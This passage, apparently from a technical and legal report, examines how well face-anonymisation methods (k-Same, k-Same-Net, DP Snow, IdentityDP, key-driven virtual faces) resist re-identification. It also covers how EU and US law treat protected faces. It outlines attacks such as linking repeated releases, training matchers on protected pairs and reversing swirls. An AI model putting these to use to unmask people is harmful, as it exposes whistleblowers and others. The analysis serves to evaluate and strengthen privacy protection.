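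Blacking out every face would protect people better, but averaging keeps much more of the picture. In an example with two faces, Newton and colleagues measured the distance between each original and its replacement using the squared differences between pixels. A black image was 14,187 units from one of the originals, while the average of the two faces was only 2,143 units away. Grouping similar faces reduces the loss further. Finding the best groups would take too long for large sets, so k-Same uses a quick approximation, which affects image quality but not the 1/*k* limit.

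### Repeated photographs break the limit

The proof assumes that each person appears only once and that the program processes a fixed set of pictures. Suppose instead that the set contains three similar portraits of Ana, and the program averages them with one of Ben and one of Carla. The group still has five pictures, but a recogniser that answers "Ana" is now right about three of them.

Separate processing can be worse. Suppose Ana posts the same photograph on two sites, each of which runs k-Same on its own users. One site groups her with Ben, Carla, Dev and Eva, and the other groups her with four different people. The matching backgrounds show that both pictures come from the same photograph, and Ana is the only person in both groups. Each site met the 20% limit on its own, but an attacker who knows both groups can identify her with certainty.

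*Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (Croft, Sack and Shi, 2021) tested this attack. The researchers assigned 135 people to two imaginary organisations, with 50 people in both, and trained a separate face generator for each organisation. They protected the faces of the 50 shared people twice, once with each generator. The attacker added up a recogniser's scores for the two pictures and chose the highest-scoring person in both groups. Its accuracy was far above 1/*k*. Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the exact groups, which a real attacker would have to estimate, perhaps from a recogniser's top *k* matches for each picture.

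An attacker can also use outside knowledge to rule out members of a group. If Ben and Carla were abroad when the photograph was taken, only three candidates remain, and the limit rises from 20% to 33%. Newton and colleagues limited their claim to what the face reveals, but most published photographs also show clothes and a place.

A site that receives photographs one at a time must also wait until it has enough faces to form a group. Todt and colleagues avoided this in their tests by averaging each face with nine faces from a separate background set. This let them protect several pictures of each person, but no two people in the test shared a protected picture any more, so the 1/*k* limit did not apply. No theorem guarantees the low recognition rates they measured.

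### k-Same-Net draws the shared face

To avoid the double outlines of averaged photographs, *k-Same-Net* (Meden, Emeršič and colleagues, 2018) replaces the averaging step with a generative network trained on 456 pictures of 57 other adults. The network's identity input has one position for each of those adults, and switching on *k* positions produces an invented face that mixes *k* of them. The program matches each group of people to be protected with one such face and gives it to everyone in the group.

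The proof still works because it requires only that *k* people share a picture, whatever its source. Meden and colleagues protected one photograph of each of 50 people and ran six ready-made recognisers against clear photographs of them. Whatever the value of *k*, the recognisers were right about 2% of the time, which is the chance rate. For *k* = 2, the guarantee allows up to 50%. An attacker with named examples could get much closer to that figure by learning which invented face belongs to which pair.

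The network can also add each person's own expression to the shared face, but then the *k* pictures are no longer identical. If Ana is the only one in her group who ever smiles, a smiling picture identifies her. Meden and colleagues therefore claim the 1/*k* limit for this version only if expressions reveal nothing about identity. Some other descendants of k-Same have the same weakness. *k-Same-Net* notes in a table that the expression-transfer step of one 2014 method does not satisfy k-anonymity.

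### Differential privacy depends on the choice of neighbours

A differentially private program *M* makes random choices. The guarantee compares how likely it is to produce the same output from two different inputs. For every pair of "neighbouring" inputs *x* and *x′* and every set of outputs *S*,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S]$$

When *ε* is small, the two probabilities must be close, so the output is only weak evidence about which input produced it. The designer decides which inputs count as neighbours, and that choice determines what the program hides.

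| Neighbours | What a small *ε* hides |
|---|---|
| Two databases that differ in one person's record | What that person's record contains |
| Two pictures that differ in one pixel | The value of any single pixel |
| Two pictures that differ anywhere within a face-sized window | Everything inside the window |
| Any two face images | Which face the program received |

A guarantee for single pixels implies almost nothing about whether people can be recognised, because photographs of two people differ in thousands of pixels. DP Snow, which turns a share of the pixels grey, has a guarantee of this kind. It uses a looser definition that adds an allowance *δ* to the right-hand side of the inequality, with *ε* set to 0. If the program greys half the pixels at random, two pictures that differ in one pixel give indistinguishable outputs whenever that pixel turns grey, which happens half the time. If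 the pictures differ in 20 pixels, all 20 have to turn grey, which happens about once in a million tries.

Todt and colleagues make this criticism after reversing DP Snow almost completely. They add that differential privacy assumes uncorrelated data, whereas the pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated. The proof may be correct and still not protect anybody, so they recommend testing a system with a formal guarantee as thoroughly as one without.

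Extending a pixel guarantee to the whole face requires a huge amount of noise. Croft and colleagues describe an earlier method that adds random values from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a width set by its scale. For a grey face of 100 by 100 pixels and *ε* = 1, the scale has to be 255 × 10,000, or 2.55 million brightness levels. Averaging the pixels in 16-by-16 blocks first reduces the scale to about 10,000, but brightness only runs from 0 to 255, so nothing recognisable as a face would remain.

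### How far can a protected picture change an attacker's mind?

If any two people count as neighbours, *ε* limits how much an attacker can learn about who is in a picture. Suppose the attacker starts with a probability *π* that the picture shows Ana. According to Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the protected picture depends on how likely Ana's face was to produce it, compared with everyone else's. Differential privacy limits that ratio to *e<sup>ε</sup>*, so the new probability is at most

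$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}\pi}{e^{\varepsilon}\pi+(1-\pi)}$$

For an attacker who starts at 1%, for example because Ana is one of 100 equally likely people, the limits are:

| *ε* | Highest possible probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 10 | 99.6% |
| 15 | 99.997% |

At *ε* = 2 the attacker still has little idea whether the picture shows Ana, while at *ε* = 10 the guarantee allows the attacker to be nearly certain. An actual attack might achieve much less, but the evidence of protection then comes from testing particular attacks, as it does for systems with no guarantee.

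This limit still holds when the attacker has background knowledge. If the attacker learns that 90 of the 100 people were abroad, the starting probability rises to 10%, and the formula applies to that new starting probability.

### IdentityDP randomises only part of the face

*IdentityDP* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2021) defines neighbours as any two face images, which is the right choice for hiding a person. The system splits a photograph into an identity embedding, computed by ArcFace, and attribute features that record pose, expression, lighting and background. It adds Laplace noise to the embedding, then generates a new face from the noisy embedding and the unchanged attributes.

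The proof shows that the noisy embedding is differentially private. Wen and colleagues extend the guarantee to the finished picture, using the rule that further processing of a private output cannot weaken its privacy. But the rule applies only if the later steps use nothing else from the original photograph, and the generator also receives the photograph's attributes. Suppose the attacker has a photograph of Ana in front of a red wall and one of Ben in front of a blue wall, and knows that the protected picture was made from one of them. If it has a red wall, the attacker can tell that it came from Ana's photograph, whatever *ε* is.

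The attributes include aspects of a person's appearance as well as the wall. Wen and colleagues report with approval that their pictures keep rare hairstyles, beards and glasses. The guarantee covers the picture only when the two photographs being compared have the same attribute features.

They also based the amount of noise on the largest distance between any two embeddings in their test set. A new face could lie further away than that, which would make the noise too weak for the stated *ε*. A designer could avoid this problem by scaling every embedding to length 1 before adding noise. The entry-by-entry differences between two such embeddings of 512 numbers add up to at most about 45.

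Wen and colleagues recommend an *ε* between 5 and 15 and use 6 in their comparisons. Even if the proof covered the whole picture, an attacker's confidence in a match could rise from 1% to 60% at *ε* = 5 and to 99.997% at *ε* = 15. The measured protection looks better. At *ε* = 6, Microsoft's Azure service classified 90.8% of the protected CelebA-HQ faces as different people from the originals. DeepPrivacy, which has no such guarantee, scored 96.1%. Both tests were naive, because Azure had not been trained on protected faces.

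### Noise on a generator's features

Croft and colleagues' own system avoids the problem with the attributes. Its generator draws a face from an identity code, without access to the photograph's pixels. The system adds noise to the facial features that the generator computes from the code, and the generator's remaining layers turn the noisy features into a picture. If the operator chooses the expression independently of the photograph, nothing else about the person reaches the output, so the proof covers the picture. A variant that preserves gender also reveals it, which could rule out about half of the candidates.

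The generator can represent only the people in its training set, so the program first approximates a stranger's face as a weighted mixture of those people's faces. This process loses the pose and background unless somebody adds them back, which could reveal the stranger's identity again.

Their guarantee also has a different form:

$$\Pr[K(x_1)=r]\le e^{\varepsilon\,d(x_1,x_2)}\,\Pr[K(x_2)=r]$$

Here *K* is the program that adds the noise, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the features of two faces, and *r* is a possible noisy result. The distance *d* runs from 0 for identical features to 1 for features at opposite ends of their ranges. The noise therefore makes similar faces hard to tell apart, but very different faces may remain easy to distinguish.

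Croft and colleagues often used an *ε* in the hundreds in their experiments, which they attribute to how they scale distances. They suggest judging a setting by its effect on similar faces, for example at a distance of 0.01. With *ε* = 300, the probability ratio at that distance is at most *e*<sup>3</sup>, or about 20. If everyone else on a list of 100 people were that similar to Ana, the attacker's confidence that a protected face is hers could rise from 1% to 17% at most. At a distance of 0.1, the ratio can reach 10 trillion, so the guarantee would not stop an attacker from ruling out people who differ that much from Ana.

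The tests used 67 people from one dataset and 68 from another. A network trained on protected faces did better than one trained on clear faces when there was little noise, but worse once *ε* fell below about 300. Very noisy examples may be poor training data, so the score of the network trained on clear faces is the better measure of risk at those settings.

### Every release uses up some privacy

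Differential privacy limits recognition across repeated releases better than k-Same, because its limit weakens by a known amount. If a program protects the same face twice with independent noise, the two values of *ε* add up. Five releases at *ε* = 2 total *ε* = 10, which raises the highest possible probability of recognition from 7% to 99.6%.

In Croft and colleagues' test with two organisations, a second picture also helped the attacker against their differentially private system, though less than against k-Same, and the gain became marginal below *ε* = 300. Someone who posts every week would publish many more than two pictures. Wen and colleagues present IdentityDP's ability to generate many different faces from one photograph as an advantage, and they generated 100 versions of each test face at every setting. Publishing all 100 at *ε* = 6 would bring the total *ε* to 600. An attacker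 could estimate the embedding behind each picture and average the results, which would cancel out much of the noise.

A program could instead draw the noise once for each person and reuse it. If it also started from the same stored embedding every time, the total privacy loss would be that of one release, however many pictures it produced. But Ana would then have the same substitute face in every picture, so her pictures could be linked to each other. To keep them unlinkable, a designer needs fresh noise for each picture, and has to limit the number of pictures or accept a weaker guarantee.

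### What does a secret key protect?

Some systems protect a face from strangers but let people with a secret key identify it. *A Key-Driven Framework for Identity-Preserving Face Anonymization* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2024) combines a face's embedding with the user's key and generates a "virtual" face from the result. A separate authentication network uses the virtual face and the key to recover features that match the original person, without reconstructing the original face.

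The key is meant to protect Ana from anyone who downloads her virtual face, but it does not protect her from the server that creates the face, which receives her clear photograph and the key. Wang and colleagues assume that this server deletes both. The authentication server also receives the key, and they assume that it follows the protocol but may analyze the data it receives for private information.

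They tested what happens when the key or the authentication network leaks. The table gives the average similarity between the recovered features and those of the original face, on LFW, a collection of press photographs, and on CelebA. The system accepts a similarity above 0.7 as a match.

| What the attacker has | LFW | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The correct key, but no authentication network | 0.50 | 0.52 |
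| The authentication network, but no key | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| The authentication network and a wrong key | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| The authentication network and the correct key | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a leaked key alone is not enough to identify someone, but by Kerckhoffs's principle a designer should expect the network to become known too, which leaves the key as the only protection. If the key leaks, an attacker can trace every virtual face made with it back to Ana, including copies that other people have saved, and a new key protects only new pictures.

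The attack with the key alone was also weak. The attacker fed the virtual face and the key back into the face generator, which had not been trained to run in reverse. Even so, the result had an average similarity of about 0.5 to the original when measured with an ordinary recogniser. The 0.7 threshold was tuned for the authentication network, and many ordinary recognisers would count 0.5 as a match. An attacker with the key and a copy of the generator could do better by training a matcher on thousands of pairs made with that key, as FaceLinkGen does with its own pairs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of threat but did not test it. They consider it impractical because the service provider would notice so many requests, but the provider can't monitor a copy of the generator on the attacker's computer.

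The length of the key matters less than it would in encryption. The main tests used keys of only 8 bits, which an attacker could guess in at most 256 tries, and Wang and colleagues recommend more than 128 bits. In good encryption, a key with one wrong bit reveals nothing, but here one wrong bit in a 128-bit key lowered the average similarity only from 0.80 to 0.69. With one wrong bit in a 256-bit key, it was still 0.70. Five wrong bits in the 128-bit key lowered the score to 0.52, no different from the score with 16 wrong bits. An attacker who had stolen almost the whole key could therefore use the scores to correct the last few bits, but the scores wouldn't help an attacker who started from a random guess.

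More importantly, no one has proved that the virtual face hides Ana from someone without the key. A long key doesn't help if an attack can bypass it, as happened when Todt and colleagues trained a network to undo a keyed shuffle of pixels. Publishing an unrelated face and storing the original separately under standard encryption would be safer, although the rest of the picture might still identify Ana.

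The key also leaves pictures linkable by design. Wang and colleagues trained their system to give a person the same virtual identity whenever the same key is used. An ordinary recogniser could tell, with an equal error rate of about 9%, whether two virtual faces shared an identity. Using a new key for each picture would prevent the linking, but the user would have to keep track of all the keys.

### When is perfect privacy possible?

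Perfect privacy is the case *ε* = 0, in which any given output is equally likely whoever is in the picture. Whether the output can still be useful depends on the data. Suppose a system reports only whether the person in a picture is smiling, and the picture is equally likely to show Ana, who smiles in 80% of her pictures, or Ben, who smiles in 20% of his. An accurate report of a smile raises the probability that the picture shows Ana from 50% to 80%, so it is not perfectly private.

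The system could add noise by reporting "smile" with probability *a* when the person is smiling and *b* when the person is not. Perfect privacy requires the report to be equally common for both people:

$$0.8a+0.2b=0.2a+0.8b$$

The only solution is *a* = *b*, so the report does not depend on whether anybody is smiling. If Ana and Ben smiled equally often, the system could report every smile accurately without revealing anything about who was in the picture.

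Calmon and colleagues showed in 2015 that data can stay useful under perfect privacy only if they contain information that can be separated from what must stay private. A photograph holds so much detail that some of it can usually be separated, but that may not be the detail the task needs. IdentityDP assumes that a network can put everything about identity into one list of numbers and everything else into another. If a person's smile, hairline or beard belongs in both lists, a system has to give up some privacy to keep those features accurate.

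## Who could match protected faces outside a laboratory, and are the images still personal data?

Someone who already knows roughly who might be in a protected picture, such as an employer or a suspicious acquaintance, is best placed to match it. A face-search company has far more photographs but no short list of candidates. Under European law, whether a picture is personal data depends partly on who holds it, so the same file can be personal data for its publisher and anonymous for a researcher who receives it.

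| Who | What they have | What they lack | Attack that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that keeps the originals | The clear picture, often with an account name | Nothing | Opening the original file |
| Employer | Named portraits, shift lists, a short list of candidates | Perhaps a copy of the protection tool | Training on staff portraits protected in the same way |
| Face-search company | A huge scraped gallery, engineers, computing power | A short list of candidates | A matcher trained on clear and protected pairs |
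| Someone who suspects a particular person | Photographs of that person, knowledge of their clothes and habits | Usually technical skill and examples to test on | Verification, or just looking |

A platform that blurs uploads on its own servers and keeps the clear versions doesn't need to match the blurred faces, because it still has the originals. An employee can open them, and a court can order the company to hand them over. If users protect their pictures before uploading them, the platform has, besides the protected pictures, only the account name and any unprotected pictures they have posted.

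Suppose a worker complains on television about safety at work, and the broadcaster blurs the worker's face. The employer can guess that the speaker is one of its few hundred staff. It has their portraits and can blur them in a similar way to train a recogniser. It also knows who was on leave that day, and a manager may recognise the voice or the jacket without any software. Matching the face would be harder if the broadcaster had replaced it instead, because the employer would first have to find out which program generated the new one.

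The chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells police forces searches of scraped photographs, told *Wired* in 2021 that the company was developing tools to sharpen blurred faces and fill in the parts hidden by masks. A face-search company could also train a matcher for any publicly available protection tool. But a search of its whole gallery would return many wrong names, so the company would depend on its customers to narrow the list.

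An acquaintance who already suspects who is in an image only has to check one name. Suppose Ben is 50% sure that a blurred figure is Ana, and he compares it with a photo of her using a matcher that accepts 60% of true pairs and 10% of false ones. If the matcher accepts the pair, Ben should be about 86% sure. For a stranger who thinks the figure could equally be any of 1,000 people, the same result would raise the probability that it is Ana from 0.1% to only 0.6%. However, Ben is unlikely to know the matcher's error rates on protected faces, and may take a weak match as proof.

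### Few documented cases, and some invented faces

There are few public records of anyone defeating a face-privacy measure to identify a real person. The best-known case dates from 2007, when Interpol asked the public to identify a man in photographs of child abuse. He had disguised his face with a digital swirl, which German police specialists reversed before the appeal. Members of the public recognised him, and Thai police arrested him within two weeks. This was a reversal attack followed by human recognition, and it was possible because a swirl mostly moves pixels around without discarding them.

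Most other successes are demonstrations. McPherson and colleagues, for example, defeated YouTube's blur on research photographs of people whose names they already had. The small number of known cases doesn't show that real attacks are rare. An employer who identifies a whistleblower has no reason to announce it, and the whistleblower may never learn how it happened.

Faces invented by a program need separate treatment. In 2020, somebody gave a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns tiny face pictures into sharp ones, and got back the face of a white man. PULSE searches for a synthetic face that matches the input when shrunk to the same size. Many faces match, and the program returns one of them. The "AI-unmasked" federal agent that Cooper and Farid describe is a similar case.

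A restored face can be checked by applying the same protection to it and comparing the result with the published picture. If the protection was a swirl, a match is strong evidence that the restoration is correct, because few other faces would produce the same picture. A match is very weak evidence for coarse pixelation, and PULSE selects its faces to pass this check.

### Whose means of identification count?

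The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Information is anonymous if no means "reasonably likely to be used" could identify the person, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Applying this standard requires deciding whose abilities to consider, much as designing a privacy test requires deciding which attacker to assume.

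The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with this problem in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected written comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code in place of a name. Only the SRB could connect the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, argued that such data are always personal because somebody can still make that connection.

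The Court rejected that argument. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as cross-checking against other information. The Court disregards a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in practice because identification is illegal or would take disproportionate effort. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

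If data are passed on to someone who may have reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the recipient does with them afterwards. The Court adds in its press release, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), that the duty to tell people who will receive their data is assessed from the position of the organisation that collects them. The SRB therefore had to inform the authors about Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them.

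The second condition is harder to meet for protected faces than for coded comments. A recipient without the key learns nothing from a random code because it has no connection with a person's name, but a protected face may keep traces of the original. Comparing that face with staff portraits is a form of cross-checking, so a recognition test is evidence about whether the recipient can identify people without the key.

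### What the data protection authorities advise

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has drafted more detailed advice. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) appeared in July and would update an opinion from 2014. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026), the public could comment until 30 October, so the wording may still change.

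The draft defines identifying somebody as distinguishing them from others in a given context, in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. A shop that recognises the same substitute face on every visit, and watches that customer more closely, might be identifying them under this definition.

The list of possible attackers is long. It includes friends, colleagues, rogue employees, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and unethical companies, although a publisher need consider only those who might get the data, directly or indirectly. The EDPB also warns against several common reasons for dismissing an attacker:

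- **Nobody would bother.** Motives are hard to establish and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident.
- **The recipient lacks the skill.** It may be able to hire somebody who has it.
- **The contract forbids it.** A contract can support technical protection, but the EDPB does not treat it as a prohibition by law.
- **The law forbids it.** This normally counts, unless there is evidence that the people concerned would break the law anyway.

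Face search is a plausible example of the last exception. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview over its scraped gallery, so a publisher cannot safely assume that legal limits alone will keep such companies from trying to match protected faces. An acquaintance may face no legal barrier, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

For the technical assessment, the EDPB proposes three criteria: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about a person from a record. Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail any of them may still be anonymous, but need further analysis.

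In a set of face photographs, a record is all the pictures known to show the same person. A permanent substitute face therefore links Ana's pictures into one large record, which is more likely to be unique.

Under the draft, an attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person in a large set, but the attacker must be confident enough to act on the result. In the EDPB's example, an attack that gets one employee's salary right doesn't count as effective, because the attacker has no way to tell whose. Most face studies report average accuracy, which can't show whether an attacker would know which matches to trust.

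### Has the definition of personal data changed?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The proposal had not become law as of early December 2026. Under it, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The EU Court of Justice, by contrast, treats data as indirectly personal for anyone who makes them available to such a recipient.

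In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which the EDPS said would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states agreed, and the position their governments adopted in October keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would also add wording on coded data and on when somebody is identifiable, so the test for personal data could still change slightly.

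Negotiations on the final text can start only after the European Parliament has agreed its position. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition, according to *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, July 2026).

### One set of replaced faces, two holders

Suppose the company with the lobby camera uses DeepPrivacy to replace every face in 3,000 frames, publishes the frames for training person detectors, and keeps the original video.

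The frames are personal data for the company. They show what its staff were wearing and doing, and anyone with access to the archive can identify someone by comparing a published frame with its original, however good the new face is. The company needs a legal basis for publishing the frames, and according to the EDPB's advice, it should not describe them as anonymous.

Deleting the video would help but might not be enough. The company would still have staff portraits and perhaps a record of who came through the door and when. If the frames carry time stamps, the company could use that record to identify Ana without using her face.

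A stranger starts with only the published frames. If nothing in them reveals the office, the stranger has no list of candidates and would have to search a huge gallery for faces that DeepPrivacy has erased. The chance of a reliable match may then be insignificant, which would make the frames anonymous for that stranger.

If a logo on the wall identifies the company and its website has portraits of the 60 staff, the stranger can run DeepPrivacy on those portraits and train a recogniser on the results. Such an attack reached 30% accuracy with 200 people, but that figure is only a rough guide here because the stranger has fewer candidates but just one portrait of each.

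Suppose the stranger's recogniser is right about 30% of the frames. If its scores don't help pick out the correct matches, the stranger can't act on any of the names with confidence. But if it is right about 90 of the 100 highest-scoring frames, the stranger has reliable names for the people in those frames. The set would then contain personal data, because the EDPB requires the protection to work for everybody in it.

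Publishing the frames on the open web also lets colleagues see them, and colleagues know Ana's coat and when she arrives. It is safer to conclude that this public release contains personal data, even if most strangers could not identify anyone from it. The company could instead remove the logo and time stamps, give the frames to one research laboratory, and control access. The frames might then be anonymous for the laboratory, much as the comments might be for Deloitte, while remaining personal data for the company.

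### A list of identifiers in the United States

US health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, give hospitals and insurers two ways to treat patient data as de-identified. One resembles the European test and requires a qualified expert to find that the risk of a recipient identifying somebody is very small, and to document why.

The other method is a checklist. The organisation removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including "full-face photographs and any comparable images", and must not actually know that what remains could identify a patient. A clear portrait therefore fails, even if nobody could find out whose it is. The rule does not specify whether a portrait with a GAN-replaced face is a "comparable image". A hospital could argue that such a portrait no longer shows the patient's face, but the list also includes identifying characteristics, and a tattoo or an unusual scar elsewhere in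 the picture might count as one.

The checklist requires much less attention to new attacks. Under guidance from the US health department, knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge that a particular dataset could identify someone. A hospital that knew about FaceLinkGen could still rely on the checklist, whereas the EDPB expects a European publisher to take the latest techniques into account.
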